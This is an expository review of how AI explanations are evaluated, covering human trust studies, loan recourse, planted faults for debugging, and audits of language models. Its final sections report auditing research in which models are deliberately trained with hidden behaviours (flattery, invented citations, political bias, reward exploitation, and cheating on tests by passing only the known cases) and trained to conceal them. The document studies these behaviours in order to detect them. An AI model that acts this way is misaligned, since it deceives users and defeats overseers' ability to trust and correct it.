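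The choice of readers matters as much, because people who can solve a problem will compare the AI's answer with their own and have little use for an explanation, while people who know nothing about the subject can't follow one. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. Most had studied some of the maths and science involved but would struggle to solve the problems themselves.

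### Readier to accept, or better at judging?

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, separates these two effects. It assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of how right it seems, and that the reader accepts any answer above some threshold. Right answers seem more right than wrong ones on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. An explanation can lower the threshold, so that the reader accepts more answers, both right and wrong, or it can reduce the overlap, so that the reader can better tell right answers from wrong ones.

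The distance between the two averages is called sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means people accept right and wrong answers equally often. The threshold, called the criterion or c, is minus the average of the same two z values, and a lower c means people accept answers more readily. Both formulas assume the impressions follow normal curves with equal spread.

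The invented lender's officers might produce these results when an AI advises them:

| What officers see | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Advice with explanation A | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Advice with explanation B | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |

Explanation A made the officers more likely to accept the advice but no better at judging it, whereas Explanation B helped them judge it. A tester who looked only at how often officers accepted right advice would prefer A.

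In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a pattern like explanation A, although their judges were 14 AI models, not people. The models judged whether answers to questions about pictures were right. When a plain justification accompanied the answer, they accepted more wrong answers (70.3% on average, up from 57.6%) and more right ones (87.4%, up from 76.7%). The criterion fell by 0.39, with no clear change in d′. Accuracy fell by less than two points, which understates the damage because the additional right answers accepted offset most of the additional wrong ones.

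Placebic explanations did not have this effect, and if anything made the models slightly less accepting. Explanations borrowed from a different question made them much less accepting. The models were apparently responding to arguments for the particular answer, not just to the presence of text. The effect did not hold for every AI judge, since two of the 14 models rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

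### An experiment with exam problems

Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random for each person. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

One group saw only the problem and the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of it. A fourth group saw a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, and the last saw a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against.

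The paper gives the share of right answers that people accepted (which it calls recall) and their overall accuracy. Because half the answers were wrong, the false acceptance rate follows from these:

false acceptance = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

For the reasoning traces, that is 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or about 55%. The last three columns below come from the same kind of calculation.

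| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Accuracy | False acceptance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 60.4% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

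The paper also prints slightly different false acceptance rates directly: 54.2%, 58.0%, 54.0%, 51.0% and 46.9%, in the same order. Combined with the acceptance rates printed beside them, these give d′ values of 0.16, 0.44, 0.57, 0.39 and 0.54, which leave the ranking unchanged. The two sets of percentages seem to be based on slightly different numbers of people, 23 or 24 per condition in one and 24 or 25 in the other.

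The abstract describes two-sided explanations as the only condition that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, because people who read reasoning traces had the same accuracy as people who read two-sided explanations and a slightly higher d′. The paper also states that only two-sided explanations led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. But in the rates it reports, summaries did this too, and traces did so by a very small margin.

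The two-sided explanations differed from the others in their effect on the criterion, which is how ready people are to accept an answer. They left people about as ready as no explanation did, while traces and one-sided explanations made people readier. Compared with two-sided explanations, traces led people to accept about 8 more of every 100 right answers and about 8 more of every 100 wrong ones. The better choice depends on whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or to reject a right one, so someone checking drug doses would probably choose two-sided explanations.

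#### How much 25 people can show

Any of these differences could be due to chance. If all the judgments were independent, each d′ would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.37. The advantage over the answer alone would be 0.34 for two-sided explanations (95% interval roughly −0.17 to 0.86) and 0.38 for reasoning traces (−0.14 to 0.90). The fall in false acceptance from 53% to 47% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since each person made eight judgments and everyone shared four problems.

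Palod and colleagues describe some effects as significant but report no significance tests. Before accounting for repeated answers, the experiment would have needed just over 100 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.35 in d′.

The study also does not isolate the effect of two-sidedness. The two-sided explanations could run to 250 words for each side, twice the limit for the one-sided ones, so people may have benefited from reading more or from taking longer. The opposing case was also sometimes weak. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, the opposing case mostly listed possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong. A weak case against an answer may be a clue that the answer is right, which would be a good way for such explanations to work.

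#### The paper's other analyses

Palod and colleagues' main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% with the answer alone, 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations. False trust was therefore lower with every type of explanation, which seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations increase it. The measure can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, if they also accept enough additional right ones.

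Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation, which supports the decision to recruit people who mostly couldn't solve the problems. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given time, two-sided explanations gave the highest accuracy, at 64.0% compared with 47.4% for the answer alone. Among people who said they could not solve it, accuracy was slightly higher with traces than with two-sided explanations (58.9% against 56.7%). These subgroups are even smaller, so the rankings within them mean little. Some of the percentages for people who said they knew the answer could come from as few as 13 judgments.

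Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a trace helpful, they had accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and were right 55.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that convincing explanations make people worse at catching errors. But participants answered this question after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer is likely to call its reasoning unhelpful.

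One-sided explanations got the most "helpful" ratings (83.0%) and traces the fewest (56.5%), although a different model had written the one-sided explanations.

#### What other experiments found

Earlier evidence on two-sided explanations is mixed. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, people checking factual claims relied less on wrong AI explanations when they saw a case for each side than when they saw only one. But they were not significantly more accurate than people who only read retrieved passages. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and sometimes the two it wrote for a claim supported the same verdict.

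One-sided explanations can also do better than they did with the exam problems. With the law school admission questions, Cohen and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5's explanations raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. The explanations also raised the share of wrong answers that people replaced with the right one, from 27.5% to 47.5%, which is a stricter standard than rejecting a wrong answer. But with the visual puzzles, people who read a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest share of any group, although the differences between groups were not quite significant.

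*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations had a purely persuasive effect. They increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve.

### How the AI's error rate changes the result

A test in which half the answers are wrong is good for measuring both acceptance rates, but its accuracy figures don't carry over to an AI that is usually right. If a share e of the answers is wrong, accuracy is

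(1 − e) × right answers accepted + e × (1 − false acceptance)

The table applies this to Palod and colleagues' results, assuming that people's acceptance rates stay the same.

| What people see | Accuracy if 10% are wrong | If 50% are wrong | If 80% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 59% | 54% | 50% |
| One-sided explanation | 72% | 58% | 48% |
| Reasoning trace | 73% | 60% | 51% |
| Two-sided explanation | 66% | 60% | 56% |
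| Nothing, and accept every answer | 90% | 50% | 20% |

The ranking of explanations depends on how often the AI is wrong, even when the explanations and readers stay the same. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, one-sided explanations seem much better than two-sided ones, mainly because they make people agree more. Someone who accepted every answer without reading would score higher than people given any of the explanations. If the AI is wrong 80% of the time, one-sided explanations do slightly worse than no explanation.

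The ranking can reverse again depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with two-sided explanations, traces raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about 8 points. If 10% of the AI's answers are wrong, people shown traces therefore accept nine more right answers for each additional wrong one. Two-sided explanations are then better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

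Acceptance rates would probably change in practice, because people who learn that an AI is nearly always right tend to stop checking it. The wrong answers in a balanced test may also come from unusually hard problems, where errors are harder to spot. A sensible approach is to estimate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers on a balanced set, work out what they imply at the AI's real error rate, and then run a smaller trial with a realistic mix.

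### Trust in misleading explanations

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied explanations deliberately made convincing to defend a wrong answer. Each of 205 people saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and had sound explanations, and 30 were wrong and had misleading ones. People rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason.

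The headline result, that trust was almost the same for misleading explanations (4.53) as for sound ones (4.59), covers only the roughly 65% of responses in which people said their rating depended on the explanation itself. People who spotted a wrong answer because they knew the subject would usually have given a different reason, which excluded their responses from this comparison. Among responses that people attributed to their own knowledge, trust was 4.47 for misleading explanations and 5.76 for sound ones. Across all responses, the gap was about 0.37 points.

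Question difficulty mattered more. On easy questions, misleading explanations scored 3.69 and sound ones 4.98. On hard questions, misleading explanations scored about 0.2 points higher than sound ones. This fits the reason for testing readers who can't solve the problem themselves, which is that an explanation can mislead them.

Participants in this study didn't have to accept or reject answers, so we can't calculate a false acceptance rate or d′ from it. A rating of 4.5 is close to the middle of the scale and might be consistent with either decision. The study shows that people often failed to distrust misleading explanations, but it can't show how much trust the explanations added, because no group saw the wrong answers without explanations.

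In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of 136 people, those who reported more satisfaction and trust tended to perform worse. One possible cause is that a good explanation of a wrong answer satisfies people but also harms their performance.

### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

People can also accept a right answer based on bad reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation with an AI's moral verdict and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the wording from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("clearly", "without doubt").

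People reported an error in 69.0% of the cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound cases.

| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement, from 1 to 7 | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

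Confident wording made people significantly less likely to report an error but barely changed their agreement or trust, so a test that measured only trust would have missed the effect. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. However, the percentages in the table combine responses to sound and flawed reasoning, so people may have become worse at spotting errors, or less willing to report one whether or not it was there.

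In the same study, people reported more of the contradictions when the AI's verdict was wrong by the dataset's labels than when it was right (82% against 55%). But they also reported errors in more of the sound reasoning (27% against 4%). If reports of real contradictions count as hits and reports about sound reasoning as false alarms, d′ was about 1.9 with right verdicts and 1.5 with wrong ones. Wrong verdicts apparently made people quicker to report errors but no better at telling contradictions from sound reasoning, though the 4% comes from only a few people.

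### Bogus explanations that did not persuade

Plausible explanations do not always make people follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which was right half the time, and could change their guesses. Half of the participants also read bogus explanations. The researchers made these by picking a line of the lyrics at random and asking ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had mattered most.

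Of the 40 people who read explanations, 7 switched to the AI's prediction at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw only the predictions. But the group with explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI. Neither difference was statistically significant. The gap in switching was 7.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

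The groups also differed before anyone saw an explanation. The people who would later read one spent longer on their first guesses and got more of them right (70% against 63%), so they may have had better reason to stick to them. Hardly anyone in either group switched to the AI's answer, perhaps because people don't like to back down from a guess they've committed to. With so few switches, we can't learn much from this design about what makes people follow the AI.

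*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* used a similar measure and reported far more switching. When a wrong suggestion differed from a person's first choice and came with a text explanation, people with no AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time, and people with AI experience switched 36.9% of the time.

### Why a good score does not make an explanation faithful

All these tests compare people's decisions with the right answer, without checking whether the explanation matches whatever produced the AI's answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek R1 answered the problems, but another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations. For the one-sided explanations, V3 was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The two-sided explanations had one of the highest d′ values, although V3 had no access to R1's reasoning.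 The traces came from R1, but people's success in using them is not evidence that R1 relied on the steps they describe.

A false explanation can lead the invented lender to the right decision. Suppose the clerk has again typed a debt of 20 for an applicant who owes 2, and the AI advises refusal. The officer reviewing the case knows that the applicant has held the same job for 20 years. If the explanation is "employment history is short", the officer will see that something is wrong and overturn the refusal, even though employment did not affect the AI's advice. If the officer instead gets the faithful explanation, "paying off 4 of debt would bring approval", and has not seen the bank statements, they may well uphold the mistaken refusal.

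## Testing whether acting on the explanation works

An explanation can help people predict an AI or judge its advice and still be useless to someone who wants to change something. The direct test is to take the action it suggests and see whether the result is better than a simpler method would achieve. For a refused applicant, the result that matters is an approval; for a developer, a repaired fault; and for an auditor, the discovery of a problem that someone has hidden.

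The tester first has to say which action should follow from the explanation. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions that nine doctors and five teachers said in interviews they wanted to take. The actions include phoning a pharmacist and requesting more information about the system, but also changes of belief, such as trusting the system more. A test that counted extra trust as success would have much the same weakness as a satisfaction rating, so it is better to choose an action whose result someone else can check.

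### Whether an applicant can use the advice

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) presents software for simple models like the invented lender's. It searches the changes a person could make and returns the easiest one that reverses the decision. If no such change exists, the software can prove it.

Advice about recourse should be valid, feasible and robust. It is valid if the model gives the desired decision once the inputs have changed as advised, feasible if the person can make the change, and robust if it still works when the model or the person's circumstances shift in the meantime.

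The refused applicant had an income of 38, a debt of 20 and a score of 28. Paying off 4 of the debt raises the score to the pass mark of 30, so the advice is valid, and it is feasible if the applicant can find the money. But it isn't robust. If the lender raises the pass mark to 31 before the applicant reapplies, the applicant will be refused despite following correct advice. Paying off 6 would have been enough (38 − 0.5 × 14 = 31), but it costs 50% more, and the extra 2 is unnecessary if the pass mark stays at 30. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) notes that such a safety margin can make advice much harder to follow, and offers a way to compute the least demanding advice that stays valid after a limited change in the model.

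A change can also be valid and possible but absurd. One list that Ustun and colleagues' software produced for a 28-year-old includes raising the number of payments that were 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1.

Sometimes only the lender can act. In data on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues found that the most accurate model left some people with no route to approval, because it used a permanent record of whether they had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing that record with one of recent defaults. In another test, they trained a model on data that excluded people under 35. The typical young adult it refused had to move some feature by at least 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 when the training data included young people.

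### When one change alters another

People can rarely change one fact about themselves and hold the rest still. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender that approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

Suppose approval requires an applicant's salary plus five times their savings to reach $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If only one input changes, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in this population save 30% of what they earn, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the total. A raise of $10,000 is then enough, instead of the $25,000 calculated by changing salary alone.

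Advice can also fail because following it changes other facts about the applicant. The invented lender might correctly tell the refused applicant that an income of 40 would get the loan approved. But if the better-paid job requires a car and the applicant borrows 3 to buy one, the new score is 40 − 0.5 × 23 = 28.5, and the lender refuses again. Karimi and colleagues therefore separate facts that people can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only when something else does, such as a credit score. Their method requires a correct account of how the facts affect one another, which lenders seldom have.

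Applicants' actions can change what the lender should conclude from the data. If many people pay off a bank loan by borrowing from relatives, their recorded debt falls, but they may be no more likely to repay. If the lender updates its model on these customers, the model would give less weight to low debt, and the next applicants who follow the advice could be rejected. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) warns about effects of this kind and favours advice that improves the person's real chance of a good outcome as well as the score.

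### Important reasons that lead nowhere

Lenders often list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores as the reasons in a refusal letter. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested how often these lists include a feature that the applicant could change to get approved. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval.

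Suppose the invented applicant's debt can only fall, in steps of 1. That leaves 20 possible debts, from 0 to 19. The applicant would be approved with any of the 17 debts from 0 to 16, so debt scores 17/20 = 0.85. Age scores 0, because the applicant can't choose to change it.

The researchers trained models on three public lending datasets and listed up to four features for every refused applicant. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. The last three columns give the share of refused applicants whose list included at least one feature that could get them approved if only that feature changed.

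| Dataset | Refused applicants with such a feature | LIME | SHAP | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

On the FICO data, 77.3% of SHAP lists contained nothing useful. That figure overstates SHAP's failure, because 59% of the refused applicants had no single change that would have worked. Among the other 41%, SHAP listed such a change for about 55% (22.7 / 41.0). On the German data, its lists helped no one. Removing features that nobody can change improved the results on all three datasets but did not solve the problem, because a feature can be changeable in principle, yet changing it may not be enough for a particular person.

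Naming a useful feature can still mislead an applicant if the letter doesn't give the direction and amount of the change needed. If only income changed, one applicant earning 4,100 a month would have had to earn at least 581 less to be approved. Another, who was using 99% of the available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. These odd results came from a more complicated model, and a letter that named only "income" or "credit use" would still have described it accurately.

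None of these studies followed real applicants. Researchers could send half of a group of rejected applicants a letter stating exactly what to change and the other half the usual list of reasons for denial, then compare how many in each half are approved within a year. They should also record how many repay, since a loan that ends in default has not helped the borrower.

### Planting a fault for developers to find

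A developer has to find a fault before repairing it. To test whether explanations help people find faults, researchers can plant a misleading cue in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and see whether people discover it from the explanations.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) trained a model on pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The model then sorted pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. Feature attributions correctly highlighted the backgrounds.

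People used this evidence less than one might expect. The researchers asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers and to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend each model. The model with the background fault got a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, while a sound model got 3 or 4. Most participants noticed that the highlighting was in an unexpected place, but some recommended the faulty model anyway. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see its wrong predictions.

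In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran a larger study with 200 people and a control group that saw only predictions. They warned only some participants about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median recommendations.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
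|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted pictures (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no method worked without a warning, because people never clearly rejected the faulty model. However, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating by a point without lowering the sound model's, which might be enough to make a developer investigate, though not to stop a sale. The influential training pictures seem only to have made people more doubtful about both models.

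TCAV with a warning was the only combination that led people to reject the faulty model. But TCAV measures the importance of concepts the user supplies, so a developer must already suspect the cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some methods may reveal cues nobody knew to look for.

Explanations can also raise false alarms. In the 2022 study, attribution methods often highlighted a hospital tag on an X-ray even when the model did not rely on it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) found something similar after adding coughs to recordings used to train an emotion classifier. The explanations located the coughs well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But they also gave a cough some importance in a model trained without the added coughs. The researchers think this was reasonable, since an unfamiliar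 noise may affect any model a little. A tester who looked only at the faulty model would not know how much highlighting is normal.

Developers can also screen for cues without reading any explanations. *UNMASK* (2026) looks at texts where a suspected cue is present but points to the wrong label. Suppose a director's name usually appears in positive film reviews. A developer could take 200 negative reviews that contain the name and 200 that don't. If the model labels 60 of the first set positive (30%) and 20 of the second (10%), the difference is about five times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The two sets might still differ in other ways, so *UNMASK* follows the screening with counterfactual checks. Any explanation method meant to find such cues should outperform this simple comparison.

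### Repairing what the explanation names

After finding a suspected cause of a fault, the developer can remove it and measure the fault again on new cases. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students marked the concepts an image classifier should not be using, which showed what to remove before retraining.

Orgad and colleagues would call a proposed exact edit to a model's weights concrete, but they would not call it validated until someone makes the edit and measures the effects.

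They also object to comparing methods that study a model's internals only with one another, because a developer could instead rewrite the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, made this comparison for steering, which means pushing a language model towards a chosen behaviour. Orgad and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning often worked better than the methods based on internals. Those methods may still have taught researchers something about the model, but a developer who only wants to change the behaviour would have little reason to use them.

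The repair should also leave the model's other abilities unchanged. If a component controls the tone of a review, changing that component should make the review warmer or colder without altering the facts. Orgad and colleagues recommend checking this on standard capability benchmarks and repeating the repair on other models and with other random seeds.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) measured both the benefit and the damage of acting on an explanation, using a safety task in which a Qwen language model had to recognise hazards. A simple classifier using the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, scoring 98.2% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. But in its own answers, the model identified only 65 of 144 hazards.

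The researchers then tried to use the internal information to correct the answers. Steering with a sparse autoencoder changed nothing, although they had found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Another steering method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had detected. This raised the number detected from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards, or from 45% to 56%. Before adopting this method, a developer would want to know how many harmless cases the steered model now flags and whether a better prompt would have caught more hazards.

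#### Why a working fix is weak evidence of faithfulness

An action can succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Suppose the invented applicant receives the false letter about a short employment history and stays in the same job for two years. A pay rise of 2 then takes the score to 40 − 10 + 0.4 = 30.4, and the lender approves the loan. The applicant followed the advice, but the length of the job did not affect the decision.

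Repairs to a model can mislead in the same way. Retraining after removing 100 suspect examples changes the model in many ways, and strong steering in any direction may disrupt a behaviour. Testers can check for this by repeating the repair on something the explanation does not identify as a cause. If removing 100 random examples fixes the fault just as often, the original fix is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

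A failed fix is also ambiguous. The letter about age was faithful, but the applicant could do nothing with it. In the hazard study, the classifier showed that the activations contained information about hazards, but not that the model used this information when it answered. Steering may have failed because those features did not affect the model's answers, or because the method was too crude to change their effect. Even when researchers know exactly which component causes a fault, that component may also support abilities they want to keep.

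### Auditing models that hide something

An auditor may not know what kind of fault to look for, or whether the model has one. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to behave badly in some way and challenge investigators to work out what they trained it to do. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team can't play again after learning the answer.

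*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could repeat the game many times. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through invented documents describing it. They then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

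The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Simple tools for prompting the target in unusual ways | 34.5% to 35.0% |
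| The same, with another model writing many prompts: text completion | 58.0% |
| The same: writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The same: forcing the first words of a reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The same prompting techniques helped a lot when another model wrote the prompts, but not when the agent had to write them itself. In two-thirds of the audits where the agent had the simple text-completion tool, it never used it. The better tools also gave the agent many more of the target's responses to read. Each audit's limit counted the agent's own writing but not the tools' output, so part of the gain may come from extra searching.

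Tools that read or alter activations helped the agent only with some models. They raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered its success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

A sparse autoencoder helped the agent audit a target that was critical of laws regulating AI. By chatting, the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 audits. With the autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government gave it ideas for what to ask. But an activation oracle led to 14 successes, and two of the prompting tools led to 15 each.

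Sheshadri and colleagues call the other common result a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces good evidence and the agent fails to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. A more capable agent might make better use of the evidence, so these rates depend on both the tool and the agent using it.

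False alarms matter in a real audit, but the scoring counted one correct guess in ten as full success, with no penalty for the nine wrong ones. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the test can't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a problem in a model that has none.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A planted flaw gives the tester a known answer to check against, but it may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training alters a small, readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that develops throughout training could be more diffuse. The method of planting can also favour particular tools. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned their flaw from documents, plausibly because a model asked to continue a text may reproduce something like its training documents. A natural flaw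 would not usually be described in the training data.

Even among planted flaws, the average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models with the milder training against confession, which may have raised success rates on similar models.

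Natural flaws may be easier to find than planted ones in some respects. AuditBench models were trained to conceal their flaws, while a model that makes an ordinary coding mistake has had no such training. Still, the CHIVE study found that activation-reading tools did not improve predictions about natural behaviours, although similar tools had helped with planted ones. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) had warned that results from tests with planted faults might not carry over to real cases. A reasonable policy is to use planted flaws to rule out tools that can't find them, then test the remaining tools on natural flaws that investigators have confirmed by other means.

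### Bau's defence of curiosity

Bau (2025) argues in *In Defense of Curiosity* that AI gives researchers a chance to study what thinking is, and that they should take it even if no application is in sight. He compares research into how models work with glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen had turned fine glass into spectacles. Galileo used the same glass to build a telescope, which impressed the Venetian senate because it revealed distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

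A reader objected that Galileo was trying to settle a major question about the planets, not just satisfying idle curiosity. Bau agreed and revised the text. Orgad and colleagues also accept that exploratory work is valuable and that nobody can predict which discoveries will become useful. They want the field to track what its findings enable people to do, without requiring every paper to have an immediate use.

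The disagreement is mostly about which research deserves support. An explanation still has to be true, and a developer choosing a tool today still needs evidence that it works better than improving the prompt. Researchers can also test an explanation long before anyone has a use for it, by altering a component and checking whether it plays its supposed role.
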